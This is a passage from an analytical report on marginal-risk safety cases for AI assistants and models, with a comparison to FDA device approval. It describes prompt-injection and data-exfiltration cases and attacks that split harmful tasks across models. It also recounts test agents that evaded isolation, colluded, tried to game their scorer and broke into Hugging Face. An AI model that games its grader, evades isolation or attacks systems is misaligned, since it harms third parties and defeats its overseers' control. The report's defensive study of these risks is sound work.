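The malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours before the package registry removed them (Kurmi, 2025). The malware uploaded what it found to new repositories in the victims' accounts on GitHub, a site where developers store code. CyberInsider's *Supply chain attack hits Nx npm package with 4.6M weekly downloads* reports that GitHub began to disable those repositories the next morning. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), an online analysis, counts 2,180 compromised accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 stolen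 credentials that still worked when checked.

Those figures measure the harm from the whole attack, not the marginal risk of the AI tools. The malware could steal many keys without the tools, and the counts don't separate what the tools found from what the rest of the malware found. The tools saved the attackers the work of writing a search that would recognise valuable files on thousands of differently organised computers, but didn't give them access they lacked. The available evidence doesn't show whether this help made a large difference or a small one. The "lost anyway" argument is stronger for Nx than for any of the other cases.

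### Criminal interest and better models

Apart from Nx, the cases above are researchers' demonstrations. There are signs that criminals are taking up such attacks, although a sceptic could say they have easier ways to make money. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, which the security company Barracuda had found by October 2026. These emails show that criminals are trying the attacks, but not that they are succeeding.

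These emails are a problem for premise 2 of the security team's argument, that an attacker would use the mailbox first. The attacker does use the mailbox, but the same message reaches both the employee and the assistant. Trying both takes no extra effort, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between an easy target and a harder one.

There is also good evidence that some assistants have become hard to fool. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret (Irarrázaval, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 2026). The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and had only a short list of security rules.

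If the emails had been independent attempts of equal quality, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, an attacker who made 5,000 varied attempts would still have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. The test conditions also favoured the assistant. After about 500 emails, it had noted in its memory that it seemed to be part of a security exercise. At first it also read messages in batches, and obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval had to change the set-up.

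Anthropic commissioned a more controlled test of its coding tool, Claude Code, in the summer of 2026. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models when the tool's automatic checks were on. Willison discusses the result in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* and would like more independent confirmation. One remaining worry is that an agent could follow plausible installation instructions and download a malicious package.

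Results from one product don't transfer easily to another. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Microsoft was still repairing the ReLeak paths in November. A firm that relies on a model's resistance to attack needs results for the assistant it plans to use, with the same connections switched on.

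### Cutting off one part of the attack

A firm can avoid relying on the model's resistance if it limits what a successful injection can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who wants to steal data this way needs all three. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they sit below an AND gate, and the chance of theft is

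p_theft = p_in × p_obey × p_out

where p_in is the chance that the planted text reaches the assistant, p_obey is the chance that the assistant then looks up the data and tries to send it, and p_out is the chance that the data gets out. The firm's earlier figures were 0.75 for p_in and 0.40 for p_obey, with nothing to block the way out, which gave 0.30. A better model might reduce p_obey to 0.004 and the product to 0.003, but 100 independent attempts would still succeed 26 per cent of the time. If p_out is zero, the product stays at zero however many emails the attacker sends. Willison argues for this approach because, in application security, "99% is a failing grade".

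| Assistant | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Messages in public channels | The user's private channels | A link in the answer |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | Incoming email | Mail, chats and files | Image addresses, links to saved files, code |
| The firm's mail assistant | Incoming email | The employee's files | Sending mail |

Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

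- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's condition that the agent can send data out. An assistant that could delete the payroll but not send it anywhere would have property C, although nobody could use it to steal the data.

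Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the firm's. The firm could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but this depends on those senders' accounts staying secure, since an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox becomes a trusted sender. It could remove B by keeping the assistant away from real data, which makes sense in a test environment, but at work the assistant needs that data to be useful. Or it could restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having an employee check each draft.

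Willison recommends restricting how data can leave the assistant, which is usually the option that inconveniences users least. OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 to limit network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Its security chief said the mode is meant for people at elevated risk and sacrifices some functions. Willison infers that the default settings don't fully protect against a determined attacker.

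However, it is difficult to find every way that data can leave. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service, and researchers got the agent to upload files there to an account they controlled. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message could leak data. Salesforce had approved an address whose registration later expired, and researchers bought it. In each case the designers had restricted property C and might reasonably have believed that they satisfied the rule.

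Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks in a diagram. In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and at one point the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that its automatic checks would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous actions. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it was making those checks the default, but the result fits the common experience of clicking "OK" without reading. Meta also warns that a user may blindly confirm a request. A safety case that counts an employee's approval as a mitigation should report how often employees refuse bad requests in practice.

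Both rules address only part of the risk from assistants. Meta excludes agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges and less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer. The Bunq attack shows that false information that appears to come from a bank can seriously harm a customer, even if no data leaves the assistant. Neither rule would have stopped the thefts from Recall or the Nx attack, because malware was already running on those computers.

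### A configuration with no added reach

The "no new access" claim can hold for a much more limited assistant, such as one that only summarises the message an employee has open. Each summary starts a new session, and the assistant can't search the mailbox, open files, remember earlier messages or send anything. It runs on the servers of the company that already hosts the firm's mail.

| Setting | What it rules out |
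|---|---|
| One message per session | An instruction in one email that draws on another email or a file |
| Plain text only, with no links or images | Data leaving through the answer |
| No tools | Sending, deleting or changing anything |
| No memory or stored summaries | A new archive for malware to steal |
| A label that names the sender, with the original message beside it | A stranger's text appearing to come from the firm |
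| The existing mail host | Another company with access to the mail |

The last setting matters because attackers can get in through an outside supplier's connection, as they did in the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025.

Even if the model obeys every planted instruction, a stranger who sends a malicious email controls only the summary of that email. The stranger already controlled the email's contents, and can't use the summary to reach anything else. Malware on the employee's computer gains nothing either, because it can already read the open message. Premise 3, that the assistant offers an attacker nothing that the mailbox does not, is now true for theft and for unauthorised actions. It will remain true if attackers get better at prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on a test of the model's resistance.

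A small risk of deception remains if employees trust a summary more than the message itself. The firm can reduce it by keeping warnings about outside senders in the mail program, where the model can't alter them.

This assistant can't answer questions about the employee's files, which was half of what the firm wanted. A separate assistant could answer them in sessions that never include mail, with the same ban on links, images, tools and memory. If a supplier's contract in one of the folders contained a planted instruction, the instruction could still distort answers about other files, but it couldn't send their contents to the supplier.

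## Safe models and agents that are unsafe in combination

The firm's two limited assistants, one for mail and one for files, are safe only while they are kept separate. If someone later lets the file assistant read the mail summaries, a stranger's planted instruction can reach an assistant that also reads confidential files, even though neither assistant has changed. Computer scientists call combining parts into a system "composition", and they have known since the 1980s that a security property can hold for each part of a system but not for the whole. The same problem affects language models and AI agents, and it weakens any marginal risk argument that relies on testing one model at a time.

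### Two secure systems that leak together

A system has noninterference if its secret inputs do not affect its public outputs, so someone who sees only the public outputs learns nothing about the secrets. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have a property of this kind and lose it when connected. McCullough's version also covers systems that behave partly at random, by requiring that any public behaviour possible with one set of secret inputs also be possible with every other set.

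Suppose two machines, A and B, handle secret messages. Each counts the secret messages it receives or sends, and at noon it publicly announces whether its count is odd or even. Each also sends a random number of dummy messages, which is as likely to be odd as even, so either machine's announcement on its own is equally likely to be "odd" or "even", whatever messages it receives.

Now an engineer connects the machines so that each sends its dummies to the other. Only A receives real messages from outside.

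| | With three real messages | With two real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages (only A counts these) | 3 | 2 |
| Dummies from A to B (both count these) | 4 | 4 |
| Dummies from B to A (both count these) | 2 | 2 |
| A's count | 9, odd | 8, even |
| B's count | 6, even | 6, even |

Both machines count every dummy, so the dummies cancel when someone compares the announcements. Each announcement is still random by itself, but together they reveal something about the secret messages. If the announcements differ, an odd number of real messages arrived.

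The leak requires messages to flow both ways. If B sent its dummies somewhere else, A would not count them, and the dummies would hide the answer again. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition preserves noninterference as long as there is no feedback. They also gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is feedback.

The other remedy is to require more of each part. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a stronger property called restrictiveness, which a combined system has if each of its parts has it. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, offers a simpler one called separability, which requires every secret history, including the secret outputs, to be compatible with every public history. The two machines fail this test because a machine that has handled nine secret messages can never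 publicly output "even". But separability only suits systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones, which rules out a lot of useful software. Engineers can also write down what each part assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. If a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities and each of two agents has a different one, they can reach it together but not alone. This is the AND gate of an attack tree, and Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Of 900 recorded tasks from public tests of agents with several tools, 42.6 per cent included a step that needed more than one capability at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules. The paper's method checks whether a group of agents can reach a forbidden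 outcome, but it can find dangerous combinations only if someone has listed the rules by which capabilities combine. Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, such a prediction is possible but can take impractically long. Engineers can still prove things about particular simple designs, such as an assistant with no tools.

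### A capable model and a compliant one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that complies but often can't do the work. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that looks innocent with an easy part that is plainly harmful, so the attacker gives the first to the capable model and the second to the weaker one. The attack doesn't require the capable model's safeguards to fail, because that model only receives requests that look innocent.

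The researchers split tasks in two ways. In manual splitting, a person decides how to divide the task. In automated splitting, the weaker model proposes innocent tasks related to the harmful one, the capable model solves them, and the weaker model uses the solutions as examples. Three of the four kinds of task gave these results:

| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
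| Code with a deliberate flaw | 3.3% (Llama 2 70B) | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 42.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% (DALL-E 3) | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | 10.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.5% (Claude 3 Opus) | 21.5% |

The fourth task was to write tweets that would lower a reader's opinion of a politician. Combining models helped there too, especially when the tweets had to persuade two readers at once, but the readers were GPT-4 simulations.

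As a control, the researchers also split tasks and gave all the parts to the same model. The table shows the better single-model result, with or without splitting, so splitting alone does not explain the gains. The evidence has other weaknesses, since GPT-4 graded the code and the scripts, the test questions were synthetic, and all these models are now obsolete.

The first row shows why marginal risk is hard to assign to one developer. Releasing the capable model adds 39.4 percentage points of risk if only the weaker one exists, and releasing the weaker model adds 42.7 if only the capable one exists. These marginal risks sum to 82.1 points, almost twice the total risk, because each includes the harm that requires both models. Whichever developer releases first can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.3 points or less. The second developer will report a similarly low figure if it tests only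 its own model.

### Harmful knowledge from permitted answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies what an attacker can learn from the answers a guarded model gives. A small helper model breaks a forbidden question into permitted ones, asks the guarded model those questions and combines the answers. Because the guarded model answers only permitted questions, it could get a perfect score on a test that counts forbidden answers.

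The researchers therefore measured what the helper learned. If p_before is the probability that the helper assigns to the correct answer before the exchange, and p_after is the probability afterwards, then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold. With natural logarithms, multiplying by p_after gives about 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second. Glukhov and colleagues describe this before-and-after comparison as a way to measure marginal risk, since it doesn't attribute information the helper already had to the guarded model.

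They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. With Mistral 7B as the helper, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a common jailbreak that tries to trick the model into answering the forbidden question itself. The permitted questions also set off the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. Splitting also leaked more than the jailbreak in chemistry and with a second helper, though one of the four differences was not statistically significant.

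Limiting how much each answer leaks is a weak defence if the attacker can ask many questions. If no answer leaks more than ε on average, k answers can leak up to kε in total, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. Ignoring that extra amount, a developer has to limit each answer to 0.001 to cap the total at 0.1 over 100 questions.

One way to do this is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing question leaks 0.1, the model could answer only one time in 100, even for honest users. Most questions reveal far less than the worst one, so this calculation overstates the problem for ordinary use. Still, Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with this kind of guarantee limits how useful the model can be.

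### Later tests

A combination can only show uplift on tasks that the weaker model can't already do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that weak open-weight models and internet searches were enough for most existing misuse tests. They define uplift as

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

and built a test from questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse and capable models without safeguards can answer. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 questions on biology and some on cybersecurity.

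GPT-5 scored 1.3 per cent when asked the biology questions directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker split the questions, the score was 50.6 per cent. The 49-point difference measures the protection refusals had given, but it isn't the uplift. The weak model scored close to random guessing, which would be 25 per cent on questions with four options, so the uplift may be nearer 25 points.

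Splitting questions lowered the score when the capable model was willing to answer them whole. Brown and colleagues conclude that the gain on refused questions came from the capable model's answers, not from the extra computation.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested seven agents that carry out tasks using online services. All seven refused far less often when a harmful task was given to them in pieces. When they failed to complete the task, they usually failed because they couldn't operate the services correctly, and that obstacle is likely to shrink as models improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that, within the model families it tested, the answers larger models were willing to give combined into more harmful results.

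An attacker can also use one model to improve another. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap to the capable model this closed:

gap recovered = (trained model − original model) / (capable model − original model)

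Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, closed 38.8 per cent of its gap with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards. An AI model graded the written answers, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone could make a weapon with them. With answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama closed 71.1 per cent of the same gap. Llama's developer could not have found this in tests before release, because Claude 4 Opus did not exist yet.

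### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

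The trouble mostly began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a fault in the test. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing agents individually could not have revealed this behaviour, because an agent tested alone has no group to take such risks for.

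This case only partly fits the pattern of safe agents becoming unsafe in combination, because the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public models and some were already trying to cheat when they found one another. Greenblatt's summary (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test relied on the agents being isolated, and they were not. A developer that expects 1,200 separate agents might prepare for many small incidents and be unprepared for one large, coordinated attack.

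According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were responsible and had breached several other services too.

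OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the consequences, some of which also reflected concern about a forthcoming model's hacking ability. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 per cent.

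The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, so their counts are approximate. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope.

### Why separate tests are not enough

A developer that says a release adds almost no risk is making a claim about the new model together with everything already available. If S is the new model and W is a weaker one that anyone can use, then

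marginal risk of S = R(S and W) − R(W)

Testing S alone measures R(S), which doesn't appear in the formula. Testing W as well gives the formula's second term but not its first.

Two results from Jones and colleagues show how little the separate tests reveal about the missing term. Both come from the task of writing code with a deliberate flaw:

| Weaker model | Alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Together | Added by Opus |
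|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

In separate tests, these two pairs would have looked almost identical, but Opus added about four times as much risk to the first as to the second. A high refusal rate therefore can't establish premise 3, that the new model gives no help that other models don't. The condition that attackers gain nothing from using two models together also needs its own evidence.

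No developer can test every combination. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more, not counting groups of three. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep reassessing a model after release, since each new model creates new combinations. A safety case that names the combinations the developer tested and the date can support a narrower claim, but not the claim that a model adds no risk to the whole ecosystem.

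### When the weaker model does most of the harm

A sceptic could reply that combining models takes time and skill, and that the weaker model may account for most of the harm anyway. The Mixtral result supports the second point, since an attacker who had Mixtral would have gained little by adding another model. The 6-point gain with Claude 3 Opus is small enough to be chance, and the combination with Claude 3 Haiku scored one point lower than Mixtral alone.

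This reply may become stronger as open-weight models improve and need less help, though only because the baseline would be worse.

Since the answer varies between pairs and tasks, a developer has to measure it. The following comparisons, on the same tasks and with the same budget, would separate the possible explanations:

| Arrangement | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | How much harm needs no second model |
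| Weaker model alone, with tasks split and several attempts | Whether extra effort explains the gain |
| Weaker model with textbooks and web search | Whether public information would help as much |
| Weaker model with capable models already available | Whether the new release improves on existing combinations |
| Weaker model with the new model | The success rate of the new combination |

Kaunismaa and colleagues made comparisons like the second and third, training open-weight models on the models' own answers and, separately, on chemistry textbooks. Neither kind of training helped much, and some results got worse, which is good evidence that the capable model's answers mattered.

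The fourth comparison can change the conclusion about marginal risk. Combined with Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Haiku reached 39.0 per cent on the flawed-code task and Claude 3 Opus reached 42.7 per cent. Releasing Opus would therefore add 3.7 percentage points if Haiku were already public, but 39.4 if no capable model were.

Success rates also don't account for cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weaker model succeeds in 4 per cent of attempts at £1 each, while a combination succeeds in 40 per cent at £20 each. A success costs £25 on average with the weaker model and £50 with the combination. An attacker who can easily check results would use the weaker model and keep trying. One who can't tell a good result from a bad one, or has only one chance, would have reason to pay for the combination.

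The costs in published tests were modest. Brown and colleagues allowed 12 calls to the capable model per task. In the method Kaunismaa and colleagues tested, the attacker pays once for the capable model's answers and for training the open-weight model, and can then use the open-weight model alone.

Developers can also deter attackers by making detection more likely. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious questions and judges them together. With one model as the judge, the chance that it would rank a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71 to 86 per cent. But the monitor works only if the provider can link all of a person's questions, and it raised many more false alarms when harmful users also asked many harmless questions. A company can't normally see what the same person asks a competitor's model, so a safety case should count this monitor as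 a mitigation only for attacks that stay within one company's service.

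## How small increases accumulate

The firm with the mail assistant is probably not its supplier's only customer. Suppose the supplier has sold the same assistant to 1,000 firms, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure through it this year. Every firm could truthfully call its own added risk small, but the supplier or a regulator has to consider the cumulative risk, which is the total of many increases that people judge one at a time. Risk can accumulate across installations of one product and over successive releases.

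### A thousand installations

If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of N installations fails is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that a single installation fails. With p at 0.001 and N at 1,000, the result is 0.63. A failure somewhere is more likely than not, although each customer should expect only one in 1,000 years.

Now suppose all the installations depend on the same login service and fail only when it does. The chance that any assistant fails drops to 0.1 per cent, but if one firm's assistant fails, so do the other 999. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several components or deployments fail together.

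Most products fall somewhere between these extremes. In the middle row of this table, a tenth of each firm's risk comes from the shared service and the rest from its own settings and staff:

| Source of the risk | At least one failure | Ten or more failures | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own faults | 63% | 1 in 9 million | 1 |
| One tenth shared | 59% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Entirely shared | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

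If installations share a tenth of their risk, a large incident becomes about 900 times as likely. A customer that assessed only its own installation would find the same 0.1 per cent risk in every row.

The expected number of failures is also the same in each row, so expected harm would be too if every failure did equal damage. But a firm breached alone can hire specialists the next morning, while one breached alongside 999 others may have to wait. If waiting raises the damage from £1 million to £3 million per firm, the expected loss across all customers is £1 million a year with independent failures and £3 million with a fully shared fault.

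### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, a service owned by the sales software company Salesloft that runs AI chatbots on corporate websites. Drift's customers connect it to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection relies on an access token, which lets one program into another without a password.

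*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the attackers used the tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft announced a "security issue" on 20 August and asked customers to renew the connection, but did not mention the stolen tokens. Google's security researchers disclosed the thefts six days later. They told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

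The victims' common weakness was a supplier that held credentials for all of them. The attackers didn't need to trick the chatbot, so a perfect score on a prompt injection test would have made no difference. Google found that the thefts involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform. The security company Wiz reports that the attackers also used the stolen tokens to open a small number of Google mailboxes. It advises Drift's customers to replace the credentials for every application they had connected to Drift.

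A single intrusion at Salesloft put hundreds of companies at risk, so attacking the supplier was not a substitute for stealing passwords from one company's employees. This was so even though a company could have argued before the breach, perhaps correctly, that its employees' passwords were more exposed than a token in Salesloft's systems.

The number of customers can also affect whether anyone attacks. Suppose it costs a criminal £200,000 to break into a supplier, and each customer's data sells for £1,000. With 100 customers the attack loses £100,000, and with 700 it makes £500,000. Each new customer therefore makes the supplier a slightly better target, which raises the risk for the existing ones. No customer would count this increase in its own safety case, because the added risk falls on other customers.

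Sharing a supplier also has advantages. Salesforce and Salesloft could revoke the Drift tokens centrally, without waiting for hundreds of security teams to act. A competent supplier may also guard its keys better than most of its customers would, which makes a failure less likely, though any failure still affects all of them at once.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Choosing different AI models protects customers from a shared fault less than one would expect, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the wrong answers that language models give to multiple-choice questions and found systematic correlations between models.

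*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Looking only at errors matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

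When models tend to make the same mistakes, a common safeguard becomes weaker. Suppose a firm sends each case to two models and asks a person to look only when the models disagree. In 10,000 cases with four possible answers, both models are wrong 100 times. If each model picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would agree on about 33 of those 100 cases, which nobody would check. If they agreed on the wrong answer four times out of five, 80 cases would go unchecked.

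Some of the correlation may come from the questions. As *Correlated Errors* acknowledges, one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, and better models may pick it for that reason. The evidence is also about mistakes on tests, and doesn't establish that the same planted instruction would fool every company's assistant. But a safety case that multiplies two models' error rates assumes their errors are independent, and these studies are good reason to ask for evidence of that.

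### Twenty small releases

Risk can also accumulate in a single product. If a developer's first version carries a risk of R₀ and each release raises the current level by a fraction g, then after n releases

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each release increases risk by 5 per cent, 20 releases multiply the original risk by about 2.65. The twentieth release adds about two and a half times as much risk as the first, although the developer can report a 5 per cent increase for both. If the developer always uses its previous version as the baseline, it doesn't have to report the total increase in any of its 20 safety cases.

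Tests that compare each release only with the previous one are unlikely to reveal the trend. Suppose 20 per cent of beginners can complete some dangerous task with the first version and 21 per cent can with the second. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need about 25,600 people in each group. If each release raised the success rate by the same proportion, it would reach 53 per cent after 20 releases, and a trial comparing the latest version with the original would need only about 30 people in each group. A developer could therefore run 20 careful trials of consecutive releases and find no significant increase in any of them, even though the success rate had more than doubled.

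A limit on each step doesn't solve the problem. Imagine a rule that no release may raise risk by more than 10 per cent. A planned upgrade that raises it by 60 per cent would fail, but the developer could divide the upgrade into five releases that each raise it by 9.9 per cent, and all five would pass. In general, the number of releases needed to multiply risk by F under a per-step limit of g is

n = log F / log(1 + g)

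rounded up to a whole number. Under the 10 per cent rule, a tenfold increase takes 25 releases, or about two years for a product with monthly updates.

Small increases in risk can accumulate even when a developer isn't trying to evade the rule. Small releases are good engineering practice and can make each step safer, because mistakes in a small change are easier to find and reverse. But they can also make the total increase in risk harder to see. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline avoids this problem, as does limiting the total, as nuclear regulators do with risk budgets.

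### "Substantial equivalence" in medical devices

The United States has approved medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones since Congress created the system in 1976, so there is a long record of how such chains turn out. A manufacturer of a high-risk device normally has to apply for premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Nearly all devices instead take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate.

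The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and there must be evidence that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This is a marginal safety claim of the form "no worse than baseline".

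The predicate may be a device that was on the market before the law took effect in May 1976, or one that the FDA has since found equivalent to another device. Comparisons can therefore form a long chain that includes no clinical trials. The FDA can't accept a predicate that it has ordered off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. But if a manufacturer withdraws a device voluntarily, even for safety reasons, others can still cite it.

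Researchers call one result "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes it as a cycle in which the FDA repeatedly clears devices whose materials, power source or place in the body differ slightly from those of their predicates.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13 per cent of these implants needed revision surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

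*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices. The lines ended in three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other implants, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

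The ASR XL also combined three features that had each appeared in earlier devices but never together. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". This is another example of the composition problem, because evidence about each feature separately is of little use in judging an implant that has all three.

The case is stronger evidence of a bad baseline and an untested combination than of small increases in risk at each step. The 95 ancestors don't prove such increases, because they form a branching family that includes parts such as stems, and nobody measured the risk of most of them. The length of the chain made both faults easier to miss, because an assessor in 2008 compared the implant with recent devices and didn't have to ask how the originals had performed. A trial might have caught the problem, which was visible in Australian registry data after nine months of use.

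Long chains also create shared ancestors. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. One, sold since before 1976, had 183. The FDA's public database contained no clinical data for any of the 11. A flaw in such an ancestor could affect many products from different manufacturers, much as a fault at Salesloft affected many customers.

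### Predicates and later recalls

Two studies published in January 2023 tested whether the choice of predicate is related to later safety problems. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* examined 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1 per cent) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices descended from matched predicates with no such recall (confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

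*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4 per cent of them by the end of 2020. The 0.8 per cent of devices that cited three or more predicates with recalls in progress were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves. Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls. This may be because combining features from several devices adds risk, or because complicated devices need more predicates.

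These are associations, and they could have causes other than the comparison. Some kinds of device are inherently dangerous, so both predicate and descendant will be prone to recalls. Regulators may also watch the relatives of a recalled device more closely. The first study's matched controls address part of this objection, but probably not all of it. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer has a weak argument if its standard of safety is a device with a known serious fault.

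High-risk devices with full premarket approval also change in small steps, through supplements to the original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall and a 32 per cent higher risk of a Class I recall. The cause is again uncertain, since a manufacturer may modify a device often because it already has problems. But the finding suggests that a demanding first review doesn't ensure that a device stays safe as it is modified.

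### The regulator's defence

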